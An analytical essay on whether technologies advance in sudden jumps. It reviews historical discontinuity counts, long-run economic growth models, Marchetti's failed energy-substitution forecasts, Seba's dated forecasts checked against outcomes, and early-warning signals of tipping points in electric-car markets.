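AI Impacts investigated 38 trends in 21 case studies. It found 88 discontinuities, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 39 of them were large. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity, and 15 had at least one large one. AI Impacts had looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the sample is "heavily skewed", as AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged. Even so, 18 trends had no discontinuity of this size.

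Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted ten large, robust discontinuities. She thought closer checking might add or remove one or two, but would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three. One was the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, which greatly reduced the time a short message took to cross the ocean. The cable failed within weeks, and customers had no lasting service until 1866, eight years after the jump in performance.

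These counts do not give the proportion of all technologies whose performance jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* makes a rough estimate from 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had a big discontinuity. If a third of those 12 held up under closer investigation, four of the 50, or 8 percent, would have had a large and robust discontinuity. The post says even 8 percent might be too high.

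### Three growth rates or one accelerating curve?

Technical performance has no single worldwide measure, but total economic output is a rough guide to what all technologies together let people produce. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) modeled world output as three periods of growth, which he called modes. The figures here are from his May 2000 revision.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Became the largest part of output |
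|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 (projected) |

To join the modes, Hanson combined the old mode's output, x, with the new mode's output, y, as

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is a simple sum. The transition is sharper for larger values of a and more gradual for values near zero. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He suggested that farming had competed with hunting for land and labor, whereas farming and industry had helped each other.

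In this formula the growth rate follows a logistic curve from the old rate to the new one, with a steepness *k* equal to *a* times the difference between the two rates. The formula for takeover time, 4.39/*k*, therefore puts the change to farming at about 2,400 years and the change to industry at about 430. Hanson nevertheless called the change to farming sharp and the change to industry smooth, because each mode has its own timescale. The change to farming lasted less than three of farming's doubling times, while the change to industry lasts nearly 70 of industry's.

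Hanson's model also made a forecast that we can now check. When he wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and his model predicted that the doubling time would fall toward 6.3 years. With his parameters, output in 2019 should have been about 2.7 times its level in 2000, but it only doubled. He also predicted that a fourth growth mode would have a doubling time of one to three weeks, assuming that the next speed-up would resemble earlier ones. He based this on only three earlier speed-ups, one of which was from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population. In the abstract of his later version, Hanson says only that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

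Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used one equation for the whole period since 10,000 BC. Without its random shocks, it makes the growth rate of output, y, equal to

s yᴮ

where s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and the solution is

y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B)

which becomes infinite in year T. Roodman's estimate of B was about 0.55. With random shocks included, the median year for infinite output was 2047. He considered this impossible as a literal forecast. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the same median year, but treats the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

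Roodman simulated 10,000 histories with the fitted model, and actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This was a mild test, because he had fitted the model to the same data. He then fitted it only to data up to 1700 and forecast 1820, when actual output turned out to be at the 95th percentile of the forecast. When he repeated this for later dates, four figures since 1990 were low, but 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, any given three consecutive figures would all be above the 90th percentile only once in 1,000 times. Roodman concluded that growth in the 19th century had broken with the past.

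Hanson's model fitted better than a smooth accelerating curve, with an average error of 1.7 percent compared with 10 percent. But his model used eight adjustable numbers to fit 54 data points, while a simple accelerating curve has only two or three. The smooth curve also lacked the random shocks that Roodman later added. Ben Garfinkel reviewed the smooth account in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and rejected a strict version in which the growth rate rises in proportion to output, so that B is 1. His objection doesn't rule out Roodman's lower estimate, since any B above zero still makes growth accelerate.

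Hanson's and Roodman's accounts are more similar than they look. In Hanson's figures, farming increased output about 190-fold, and the next mode's growth rate was about 150 times as high as farming's. A smooth curve with B at about 0.95 would give the same rise in growth rate for the same rise in output. The accounts differ mainly on whether the growth rate was constant or slowly rising between the steps, particularly during the thousands of years of farming.

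The early data can rule out a single constant growth rate, but they are too sparse to settle that disagreement. Hanson had only one population estimate between 2 million BC and 10,000 BC, of half a million people. Either steady growth or a few sudden bursts could have produced it. Roodman's first two figures are 5,000 years apart, about twice the length of the transition to farming in Hanson's model.

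Most of these early figures are also estimates of population, not output. Roodman's starting figure of $1.6 billion is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year, in 1990 dollars. McEvedy and Jones, whose population estimates Hanson also used, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often". A twofold error in such a figure could create or hide an acceleration.

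### One series, several shapes

Roodman's output series shows how much a chart's scale can change a trend's apparent shape. Output was $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. An *equal-ratio*, or logarithmic, scale gives every tenfold increase the same space.

| Scale of the chart | Share of its width before 1820 | Share of the rise before 1820 | Apparent shape |
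|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 1% | Sudden jump |
| Equal ratios for output | 98% | 57% | Upward bend |
| Equal ratios for output and for years before 2047 | 65% | 57% | Nearly straight line |

The line is straight partly because Roodman took 2047 from the fitted model. Measuring time backward from that year gives the 6,000 years after 10,000 BC as much room as the ten years from 2027 to 2037. The chart also hides large errors. The line puts output in 1820 at about $1.9 trillion, two and a half times the actual figure, but the gap looks like a slight dip because output rises 46,000-fold across the chart.

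The time between readings has a similar effect. The figures for 1820 and 2019 alone would show a 99-fold jump, but growth between those years averages 2.3 percent a year. With M'Hamdi and Jeong's threshold of 26 percent, yearly readings would show no advances. Growth of 2.3 percent a year comes to about 26 percent a decade, so with a reading every ten years, faster decades would count as advances and slower ones as pauses. Readings a century apart would show one unbroken advance.

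The shape of the curve also depends on what is measured. Average output per person rose from $400 to roughly $700 in the nearly 12,000 years before 1820, then to about $9,600 by 2019, which looks like a sudden change even on a logarithmic scale. World population growth, by contrast, peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, so a chart of population in recent centuries looks more like an S-curve that has started to level off.

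## How have forecasts of whole-system displacement turned out?

In the 1970s, researchers used Fisher and Pry's model to forecast which fuels would supply the world's energy. In *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (1975), Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist at the international research institute IIASA in Austria, treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as products competing for one market. He and his colleague Nebojsa Nakicenovic later tried this approach on about 300 cases, including the whole world, single countries and their electricity industries. Similar graphs soon influenced policy. *Toward a New Energy History* (Gross and Needham, 2026) reproduces one from President Carter's National Energy Plan of 1977.

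### A rule for more than two fuels

Fisher and Pry's method handles two products, whose shares always add up to 100 percent. If three or more fuels each followed their own logistic curve, their shares usually wouldn't add up to 100 percent. Marchetti and Nakicenovic's 1979 report on the project, for which Peterka and Fleck had worked out the theory, dealt with this by having every fuel except one follow a rising or falling logistic curve. The exception was the oldest fuel whose share was still growing, and its share was whatever remained after subtracting the others from 100 percent.

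Suppose that oil has 50 percent of the market, coal 40 percent and gas 10 percent. Coal is declining, and the ratio of its share to the rest of the market shrinks at a continuous rate of 5 percent a year. The same ratio for gas grows by 5 percent a year. Oil is the oldest fuel still growing, so its share is what remains after coal and gas.

| Year | Coal | Gas | Oil (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
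| 0 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 20 | 20% | 23% | 57% |
| 40 | 8% | 45% | 47% |

Oil's share rises and then falls, although the calculation has used no information about oil itself since year 0. On the Fisher–Pry plot, its path curves downward and then begins to straighten as it falls. Marchetti and Nakicenovic looked for the point where the path was straightest relative to its slope. From then on, they modelled oil's decline as logistic and calculated the share of gas, the next-oldest fuel, as the remainder. Marchetti called this rule "First in - first out".

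Under this rule, new fuels never affect one already in decline. In their executive summary with Peterka and Fleck, Marchetti and Nakicenovic described the "deadly fight" as one between growing technologies of different ages. New nuclear plants would therefore take their share mostly from gas and hardly affect coal.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic found that a new fuel took about 100 years to grow from 1 to 50 percent of the world market. That corresponds to a *k* of 0.046 a year and a takeover time of about 95 years, much longer than any in Fisher and Pry's list. Substitution seemed to follow a fixed schedule, and wars, depressions and price swings seemed to make no lasting difference.

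In their backtest, they fitted the curves to data from 1900 to 1920 and extended them to about 1970, through a depression and a world war. The largest error, for natural gas, was about seven percentage points. The result looked impressive, but the test was easier than a real forecast because they had worked out the rule for the remainder from cases whose outcomes they already knew.

### The forecast for 2000

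The real forecast was much worse, over a period half as long. *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) compares Marchetti's predicted shares for the end of the century with the actual shares. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, gives the shares for 2024.

| Fuel | Forecast for 2000 | Actual, about 2000 | Actual, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 34% |
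| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | 25% |
| Coal | 10% | 25% | 28% |

The forecast was 12 percentage points too low for oil, 15 too low for coal and 27 too high for gas. For 2000, the model calculated gas's share as the remainder after the other fuels, so the underestimates for oil and coal added up to the overestimate for gas. Marchetti recognized how much the method depended on new fuels taking share from the remainder. One of his graphs assumed that the United States would get no nuclear power or other new source, and it showed gas eventually supplying all the country's energy, a situation he called absurd.

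The gap between coal's forecast and actual shares has kept growing. At the usual pace of a century to move between 1 and 50 percent, a fuel falling from 10 percent in 2000 would have reached about 3 percent by 2025, but coal's share was still more than a quarter. Marchetti and Nakicenovic projected that oil would virtually disappear as an energy source in West Germany by 2000, but it still supplied more than a third of Germany's energy that year.

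The forecast for nuclear power went wrong in a different way. Based on official construction plans as well as past growth, Marchetti and Nakicenovic assumed that nuclear power would reach 6 percent of world energy in 2000, which was about right. But a logistic curve through 1 percent in 1972 and 6 percent in 2000 reaches about 24 percent in 2024, when the actual share was 5 percent.

A caption in the 1975 paper warned that the graphs illustrated the method and were not meant as predictions, and the 1979 report called its projections exploratory. But Marchetti rejected the demand that he explain the regularity before using it, because laws "work or don't work". Without an explanation, he could not tell which changes in the world would end the regularity.

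### Smil's critique and two attempts at repair

The energy historian Vaclav Smil argued in 2000 that after the oil crisis of 1973 fuels had mostly stopped replacing one another and settled into "largely stable energy shares" (quoted in Devezas and colleagues). He pointed to the return of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's growing efficiency. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had judged that the price rises after 1973 were not enough to change the rates of substitution.

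Smil (2008) added in *Moore's Curse and the Great Energy Delusion* that coal supplied about 27 percent of the world's commercial energy in 1973, less than 24 percent in 2000 and nearly 29 percent in 2008. A fuel in permanent logistic decline cannot regain share. The world's energy from coal had also doubled since 1973.

In *Energy at the Crossroads*, Smil (2006) found equally large errors in forecasts made without logistic curves. The US Atomic Energy Commission had forecast 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2000, but less than a tenth of that existed. Amory Lovins, who opposed nuclear power, had expected small-scale renewable sources to supply 30 percent of American energy by the same year, but they supplied a tenth of the amount he predicted.

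Smil's explanation was that forecasters ignored how slowly energy systems change. Marchetti also thought energy systems changed slowly, so they disagreed mainly about whether the change was regular. The recent growth of solar power is evidence against slow change as a general law. Solar rose from about 1 percent of the world's electricity in 2015 to 8.7 percent in 2025, which would have taken nearly 50 years at Marchetti's pace. Electricity is only part of the energy market, but solar still started much faster than coal, oil or gas did.

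Two groups of researchers have tried to fix the model. One of them, Devezas and colleagues, combined oil and gas into one competitor and added energy efficiency as another. If the economy produces 1.5 times as much per unit of energy as in the base year, for example, they divide a fossil fuel's 45 percent share by 1.5. That leaves the fuel with 30 percent, and they assign the other 15 points to efficiency. Fossil fuels then appear to decline as the model predicts, even if the world burns more of them each year. The change makes the graph look regular again but does not help forecast how much coal the world will use.

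Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, dates the first deviations to the mid-1960s and concludes that the original model is "unquestionably no longer valid". He combined coal with oil because both are heavy polluters, and fitted new curves to data from 1965 to 2020. The two repairs put oil in different groups, which is a reason for caution because anyone free to regroup the fuels after the fact has a good chance of finding a straight line.

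Modis's forecasts have had mixed results so far. He expected solar to overtake wind after 2024, which it did in 2025. He also expected coal to fall to 157 exajoules in 2025, but it reached a record 166. He projects that solar will supply 26 percent of the world's energy in 2050. Marchetti had used the same kind of curve to rule out a sizable share for solar or fusion before 2050.

### RethinkX and the X-shaped graph

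The entrepreneur Tony Seba, who founded the think tank RethinkX with the investor James Arbib, expects much faster change. Libby summarizes RethinkX's reasoning in *The pattern of disruption*. A new technology gets better and cheaper as companies make more of it. Once it is the cheaper way to meet an important need, its share rises along an S-curve while the old technology's falls, and the two lines form an X.

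RethinkX expects several falling costs to converge. A driverless electric taxi, for example, needs cheap batteries, sensors and computing. If it also runs for most of the day, it spreads its purchase price over many more miles. The purchase price of a $35,000 car works out to 23 cents a mile if the car lasts 150,000 miles, and 7 cents if it lasts 500,000.

The new technology also enlarges the market, because people use more of something when it becomes cheaper. The old industry can lose customers, raise its prices and then lose more customers, as happened with the telegram. This feedback is the best reason to expect the final stage of a takeover to be faster than in a forecast based only on the new product's price.

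Seba calls such a takeover a phase change because the new system should have different properties from the old one. In *Rethinking Energy 2020–2030*, Adam Dorr and Seba (2020) argued that a grid running on solar, wind and batteries would need far more generating capacity than an ordinary grid to get through dark winter weeks. For the rest of the year it would have a large surplus of almost free electricity, which could support new industries.

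The X formed by the old and new technologies' market-share curves adds less evidence than it seems to. When two technologies divide a market, the old one's share is always 100 percent minus the new one's, so every substitution produces an X, even if the old product's sales are still rising.

RethinkX also chose its examples after the outcomes were known. Libby mentions hybrid corn, nylon, television and the replacement of Neanderthals by modern humans, but no technologies that failed to take over as promised. Smil's 2008 list includes two such failures, breeder reactors and fuel-cell cars. Some of Libby's other examples, such as the growth of the American nuclear arsenal, are not replacements.

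Synthetic rubber shows how much the choice of dates matters. Libby reports that its market share rose from zero in 1941 to more than 80 percent by 1944, after Japan cut off most of America's natural rubber during the war. Fisher and Pry, who followed the same substitution over a longer period, put its takeover time at 58 years. Natural rubber still makes up nearly half of the rubber used worldwide.

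### Seba's dated forecasts

Seba has made forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong. In the subtitle of his book *Clean Disruption of Energy and Transportation* (2014), he forecast that oil, nuclear power, natural gas, coal and conventional cars would be obsolete by 2030. In *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030*, Arbib and Seba (2017) forecast that shared driverless electric cars would provide 95 percent of American passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval, which they expected in 2021. In 2019, RethinkX forecast that proteins made by microbes would halve the number of cows in the United States by 2030.

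| Forecast | Latest position |
|---|---|
| Cost of solar capacity falls 70% during the 2020s | Down about 35% by 2024, after inflation |
| About 57,000 gigawatts of solar by 2030 if past growth continues | About 2,400 at the end of 2025 |
| World oil demand peaks at 100 million barrels a day by 2020 and falls to 70 million by 2030 | 103 million in 2025, still rising |
| 95% of US passenger miles in shared driverless cars by about 2030 | Well under 1% |
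| Half as many US cows by 2030 | Down about 9% from 2019 to January 2026 |

The solar cost forecast has been the most accurate. It predicted a 70 percent fall over ten years, which implies a fall of about 38 percent after four years at a constant annual rate. The International Renewable Energy Agency's global average cost for large projects fell from $883 per kilowatt in 2020 to $691 in 2024, or about 35 percent after adjusting for US inflation. Projects in the United States still cost considerably more than the global average.

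Seba was less accurate about how fast solar capacity would grow. It had grown by about 43 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, and he calculated that the same growth would let solar supply all the world's energy by 2030. Capacity then grew by about 27 percent a year, which left it at less than a quarter of his trend by 2025, though still far above most official forecasts. To reach his figure of 57,000 gigawatts by 2030, it would have to grow by nearly 90 percent a year after 2025.

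The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) reports that oil consumption grew by 1.3 percent in 2025. To meet Seba's forecast, it would have to fall by more than 7 percent a year until 2030. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 disrupted supplies, so a fall in 2026 alone would be weak evidence that electric taxis were replacing oil. China's use of gasoline and diesel has declined for two years, which is better evidence for Seba's forecast. About a quarter of new cars sold worldwide in 2025 were electric or plug-in hybrids.

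The forecast for driverless cars was the boldest and is the furthest from coming true. Waymo, the largest American operator, aimed to provide a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. Even if it met that target and rides averaged five miles, its customers would travel about 260 million miles a year, less than 0.01 percent of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive.

Arbib and Seba made the date depend on approval, and California did not allow paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. Counting the ten years from then would move the deadline to August 2033. But a logistic curve that rises from 0.01 percent at the end of 2026 to 95 percent in August 2033 has a takeover time of about two and a half years. The shortest takeover time on Fisher and Pry's list, for Japanese detergent, was just over eight years.

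The price advantage behind the forecast had not appeared either. Arbib and Seba expected a shared driverless ride to cost a quarter to a tenth as much per mile as owning a new car. In spring 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that the average ride in San Francisco cost about $20 with Waymo and less than $16 with Uber.

The number of cows has fallen, but apparently for other reasons. Drought and expensive feed led ranchers to sell animals, while the number of dairy cows rose slightly. Beef prices reached record highs, whereas they would have fallen if customers were abandoning beef for a cheaper product.

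### Do new energy sources only add to old ones?

The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *More and More and More* (2024) that the world has never gone through an energy transition. He says histories that divide the past into ages of wood, coal and oil are misleading because the world went on to use more of each. He traces the term "energy transition" to atomic scientists. In their field, it meant an electron moving from one energy level to another. He criticizes graphs like Marchetti's for showing each fuel's share of total energy use, which can fall while consumption of that fuel rises.

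Marchetti had acknowledged in 1975 that phasing out a source need not reduce its production in absolute terms, but many readers took his forecasts of substitution for forecasts of displacement. Even his curve for wood was doubtful, because he and Nakicenovic had no world figures for firewood after 1950 and assumed that little was still being used. Smil estimates that the use of wood and crop residues roughly doubled during the 20th century, and that these fuels still supplied about 10 percent of the world's energy in 2005.

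Fressoz also argues that energy sources depend on one another. Coal mines needed timber to hold up their roofs, and he calculates that British mines in the early 20th century used more wood for this than the country had burned as fuel in the 1750s. The oil industry needed steel for its wells, pipelines and tankers, and steelmakers needed coal. A new source can therefore increase demand for the one it is supposed to replace. The X-shaped graph leaves this out because it shows the two technologies only as competitors.

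Researchers who study transitions accept much of this history but draw different conclusions from it. Gross and Needham agree that new energies "almost never wholly replace old ones". They still use the word "transition", and they don't want readers to believe that a meaningful transition is impossible.

World totals also obscure the collapse of old energy sources in some countries. Britain used more than 200 million tonnes of coal a year in the 1950s and closed its last coal-fired power station in September 2024. A 2012 study by Bruno Turnheim and Frank Geels found that British coal mining lost markets and political support over decades. Fressoz objects that rich countries import goods made with coal elsewhere. This is true of steel, but Britain stopped burning coal for electricity mainly because gas and wind replaced it.

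Vadim Vinichenko, Aleh Cherp and Jessica Jewell (2021) searched systematically for cases of displacement and found 147 episodes between 1960 and 2018 in which a country's use of a fossil fuel for electricity declined substantially. Most of the fastest declines happened as countries replaced oil after the 1970s price shocks. The study shows that displacement has happened many times, but rarely in a large country at the speed that strict climate targets would require.

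Fossil fuels made up 86 percent of the world's energy supply in 2025. Another reply is that this measure of energy supply includes wasted heat. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy*, point out that it counts all the heat in the fuel, about two-thirds of which is wasted, but only the electricity a solar panel produces. They cite figures for transport in which 105 units of energy, almost all from oil, do 20 units of useful work. Electric vehicles would need to supply that useful work, but most of the wasted energy would not need replacing.

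The accuracy of Marchetti's solar forecast also depends on the choice of measure. His later graph put a combined solar and fusion source at 1 percent of world energy in the mid-2020s. By the Energy Institute's method, solar power alone supplied about 1.7 percent in 2025. Marchetti and Nakicenovic counted nuclear power as the fuel a power station would need to generate the same amount of electricity. If solar, wind and hydropower were all counted that way, solar's share would be about 4.5 percent.

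Fressoz's main point still holds under better accounting. Every energy source, including coal, oil and gas, reached a record level in 2025. But the world has begun to use less coal to generate electricity, which is coal's largest use. IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that coal-fired generation fell by about 0.5 percent in 2025 because renewable and nuclear output grew by more than total generation. According to Energy Connects' *Renewables Topped Coal in Global Power Mix in 2025, Ember Says* (2026), renewables supplied 34 percent of the world's electricity that year and coal supplied 33 percent.

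One small decline could easily reverse, but conditions are becoming less favorable to fossil fuels. World electricity use grew by 3 percent in 2025. If solar again grew by 30 percent and wind by 8.2 percent, as they did that year, they would add electricity equal to 3.3 percent of the 2025 total. That alone would cover another year of 3 percent growth and displace some fossil generation. Nothing comparable has yet happened in steelmaking, where Fressoz's argument is stronger.

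### Missing parts and improved rivals

In *Innovation ecosystems and the pace of substitution* (2016), Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor offer a more general explanation of why takeovers stall. They argue that forecasters compare the new product with the old one and overlook what each needs from other companies. A better product cannot spread until its *complements*, the other things customers need to use it, are ready. Meanwhile, suppliers may extend the old product's life by improving its complements.

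| | Old technology has little room to improve | Old technology can still improve |
|---|---|---|
| **New technology's complements are ready** | Fast takeover | Long coexistence |
| **Complements are missing** | Delay, then fast takeover | Slowest takeover |

They tested this on ten changes of technology between 1972 and 2009 in lithography machines, which print circuits on computer chips. These machines shine light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer circuits, but a new machine is of little use until other companies have developed masks and resists for it. Better masks and resists can also let an older machine print finer circuits than its makers had thought possible.

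The pace of the ten takeovers fitted the table well. However, ten cases from one industry is a small sample, and a missing complement is easier to identify after a delay has occurred.

The same industry later abandoned a planned move from light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers to light with a wavelength of 157. The new machines needed calcium fluoride lenses, which were hard to produce, and the masks and resists also caused trouble. Engineers then found that they could print finer circuits with the existing light by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Intel dropped the 157-nanometer technology from its plans in 2003. A forecaster who had fitted curves to earlier generations would have wrongly predicted that it would take over.

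Complements also help explain the energy forecasts. Marchetti and Nakicenovic noticed that natural gas often grew unusually fast until it had as much as 10 percent of a market. They suggested that this was because gas could use existing local pipes, so suppliers at first had to build only the long-distance lines. Extending that early growth would overestimate later growth, because later customers needed new local pipes. Solar power now has a similar advantage because it feeds into existing grids, but a grid that gets most of its electricity from the sun needs storage and new transmission lines.

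Arbib and Seba were right to expect cheaper batteries for driverless taxis. But operators had to map each new city, test their cars there, get permission from regulators, and set up depots and remote support. Most of this work does not get cheaper when factories produce more cars. Meanwhile, ride-hailing apps improved the old system by letting customers summon an ordinary car and driver in minutes.

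The case in the lower-left cell of the table is the hardest for a forecaster to recognize. High-definition television sets worked years before most people had a reason to buy one, because studios needed new cameras and broadcasters needed new transmission standards. Sales of ordinary sets gave no sign of the coming change. Low early sales of a new product can therefore mean either that it will never spread or that one part of the system it depends on is still missing.

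## Can warning signs show that a switch is near?

A market close to a tipping point should take longer to return to normal after a disturbance. Scientists call this *critical slowing down* and look for it in lakes, forests and ocean currents that may be about to change state. It could help technology forecasters, since early sales are a poor guide to a coming jump. Researchers have looked for it mainly in the electric car market. They found signs of it, but have not yet used it to correctly forecast a switch in sales.

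### Why recovery slows

Suppose a fuel shortage briefly raises interest in electric cars. While petrol cars dominate, habit and a lack of chargers pull interest back to its usual level. As electric cars improve, that pull weakens, so interest takes longer to fall back. At the threshold, the pull disappears and a small disturbance can grow instead of fading.

Let x be the gap between interest and its usual level, and let a be the share of that gap that survives from one period to the next:

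x(t + 1) = a x(t) + new shock

If a is 0.5, half of a disturbance remains after one period and a quarter after two. When a is close to 1, disturbances fade very slowly.

Researchers can detect this even if there is no single large shock to follow. More of each gap carries over into the next, so successive readings become more alike. The correlation between each reading and the next, called the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, equals a. The readings also spread more widely, because old shocks accumulate before they fade. If V is the variance of x (its average squared size) and s² is the variance of the new shocks, then in steady conditions

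V = a²V + s², so V = s²/(1 − a²)

| Share surviving each period, a | Periods for a disturbance to halve | Variance, if s² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

When *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples even though the shocks are no larger. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) describes the increases in *a* and in variance as signs that a system has lost resilience.

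Loss of resilience does not always end in a jump. In the earlier threshold model with K = 1.5, if everyone reconsiders once per period, *a* rises from 0.39 when the two technologies are equally attractive to 0.87 just before the jump. With K = 0.9, *a* also reaches 0.9 as adoption passes 50 percent, but adoption changes smoothly throughout.

To look for slowing in real data, researchers first subtract the long-term trend. They then calculate autocorrelation and variance over a moving window, such as the previous two years, and check whether these rise over time. They usually measure this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every later reading is higher than every earlier one, 0 if there is no overall trend and −1 if every later reading is lower.

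The method has had mixed results outside technology. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, describe an experiment in which ecologists altered a lake's food web and signals appeared more than a year before the lake finished changing state. In five natural lakes that had shifted, researchers often found signals in advance, but the indicators agreed poorly with one another. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, found no slowing before 105 seizures in brain recordings from 28 people. In models of electricity grids, *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013) found slowing consistently, but autocorrelation rose early enough to be useful in only a few variables. A technology forecaster would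 likewise have to know which variable to watch.

### Interest in used electric cars

Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, studied which adverts British car buyers looked at. Auto Trader, the country's largest car-selling website, gave them daily figures covering the start of 2018 to July 2023. About 94 percent of the adverts were for used cars. The researchers calculated the share of each day's views that went to battery-electric cars.

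That share jumped five times. Two jumps followed government announcements in 2020 about banning new petrol cars, one came during the fuel shortage of September 2021, and two came when fuel prices rose sharply in March and June 2022. Boulton and colleagues measured how long the share took to fall three-quarters of the way back. It took more than six times as long after the June 2022 jump as after the November 2020 jump.

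Autocorrelation and variance also rose, with Kendall's tau values of 0.76 and 0.89. When the researchers randomly shuffled the detrended data, they got an equally strong upward trend in autocorrelation only 1.6 percent of the time, and in variance less than 0.1 percent of the time. The results were weaker when they divided the cars by price. Most trends were upward for cars below about £60,000, but they were generally not statistically significant.

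Other explanations could account for much of this. A government announcement is over in a day, while fuel can stay expensive for weeks, so interest may have returned to normal slowly in 2022 because the disturbance lasted longer. Boulton and colleagues argued that measuring each recovery relative to the size of its jump adjusts for differences between events, but it does not adjust for how long they lasted.

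Growth in the market can also raise the variance. Electric cars' share of Auto Trader enquiries rose from 0.9 percent in 2019 to 7 percent in 2023. If the share of views grew as much and its fluctuations grew in proportion, the variance would increase about 60-fold without any slowing. Subtracting the trend does not remove this effect.

Lennart Baumgärtner, who refereed the paper, objected that a single jump affects every two-year window that includes it. The autocorrelation series has 1,286 daily readings, but five and a half years of data contain fewer than three two-year windows that don't overlap. He also doubted the shuffling test, because shuffling removes the correlation between one day's value and the next. Boulton and colleagues replied that the test was meant to do this, to show what trends could arise by chance. They analyzed the shuffled data with the same overlapping windows,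 which partly answers the objection about overlap. But a better comparison would be with a market whose autocorrelation stays constant, because even in a stable market each day's value is correlated with the previous day's.

The other referee, Gianluca Grimalda, wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to infer a coming switch from a few slow recoveries. Boulton and colleagues agreed that a tipping point was "not yet firmly established". In the published paper, they say that interest may have tipped in some price ranges and that a tipping point in sales may follow, but they give no date.

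Sales have since grown without a visible jump. char.gy's *Second-Hand, In Demand?* quotes industry figures showing that battery-electric cars made up 1.7 percent of used-car sales in 2023 and 2.5 percent in 2024. At a trade meeting that Broker News covered in July 2026, dealers described used electric cars as "at a tipping point", and one said the market had grown by 32 percent in the first quarter, after 45 percent in the previous 12 months. If total used-car sales stayed constant, that growth would bring the share to just under 5 percent. A logistic curve through the 2023 and 2024 figures also gives about 5 percent for 2026, so a gradual takeover is enough to explain the sales so far.

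### The market share of petrol and diesel cars

Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles*, applied the same statistics to about 11 years of data on the combustion-engine share of new-car sales. Autocorrelation and variance rose before 2020 in China and in the combined figures for Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and the combustion share then fell sharply in these markets. The United States had neither a consistent signal nor an abrupt fall.

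The American comparison makes the result more persuasive, but the study did not forecast the switch. Mercure and colleagues ended each series at the start of 2020 because they knew the sharp declines began then, which also kept the pandemic out of the data. Years before the team published the signals, Lam and Mercure (2022) had written that the world "may have" crossed an irreversible tipping point.

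The fluctuations may also have grown simply because combustion cars had lost some of the market. When hardly anyone buys an electric car, the combustion share stays close to 100 percent and can barely move. It can fluctuate more once other types of car have a few percent of the market, especially if buyers rush to beat the end of a subsidy.

Besides these signals, Mercure and colleagues looked for rapid changes in market share, falling costs, and a growing range of electric models alongside a shrinking range of combustion models. The United States met all these criteria except the loss of resilience. In their computer simulation, electric cars also dominated the fleets of Europe and China by 2050, but this is only partly independent evidence. The simulation assumes that consumers are more likely to choose a technology that already has a large market share, which is one of the feedbacks that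 could cause tipping.

The claim became stronger as it spread. The paper's abstract says that the tipping point "has occurred or lies within the next few years" in Europe and China. The University of Exeter's *‘Tipping point’ to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China* announced an "irreversible shift", and the headline of newmobility.news' *The point of no return* (2026) said adoption could no longer be undone. But the paper defines tipping as a move toward dominance without further changes in policy. This definition doesn't cover what would happen if governments withdrew their existing support, which Mercure urged them to maintain or strengthen.

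Some governments have withdrawn support. American electric-car sales were 28 percent lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after federal purchase incentives ended, according to newmobility.news. This is compatible with the study, which did not report that the United States had tipped. Germany is a harder case because the study did report a signal there. Its sales of battery-electric cars fell by more than a quarter in 2024 after the government ended its purchase subsidy, then recovered in 2025. The recovery is some evidence of resilience, but carmakers also faced stricter European emission limits that year.

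### Missed switches and false alarms

Slowing gives advance warning only if conditions drift gradually toward a threshold. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes such switches from those caused by random shocks and those that happen because conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. A sudden decision can also leave no time for a signal. Data from October 2016 could not have shown that India was about to withdraw most of its banknotes. Boulton and colleagues acknowledged that a worldwide ban on selling combustion cars could also leave no time for a signal.

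The measurements can also mislead during a gradual change. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) notes that variance may rise when no switch is approaching, or fail to rise when one is.

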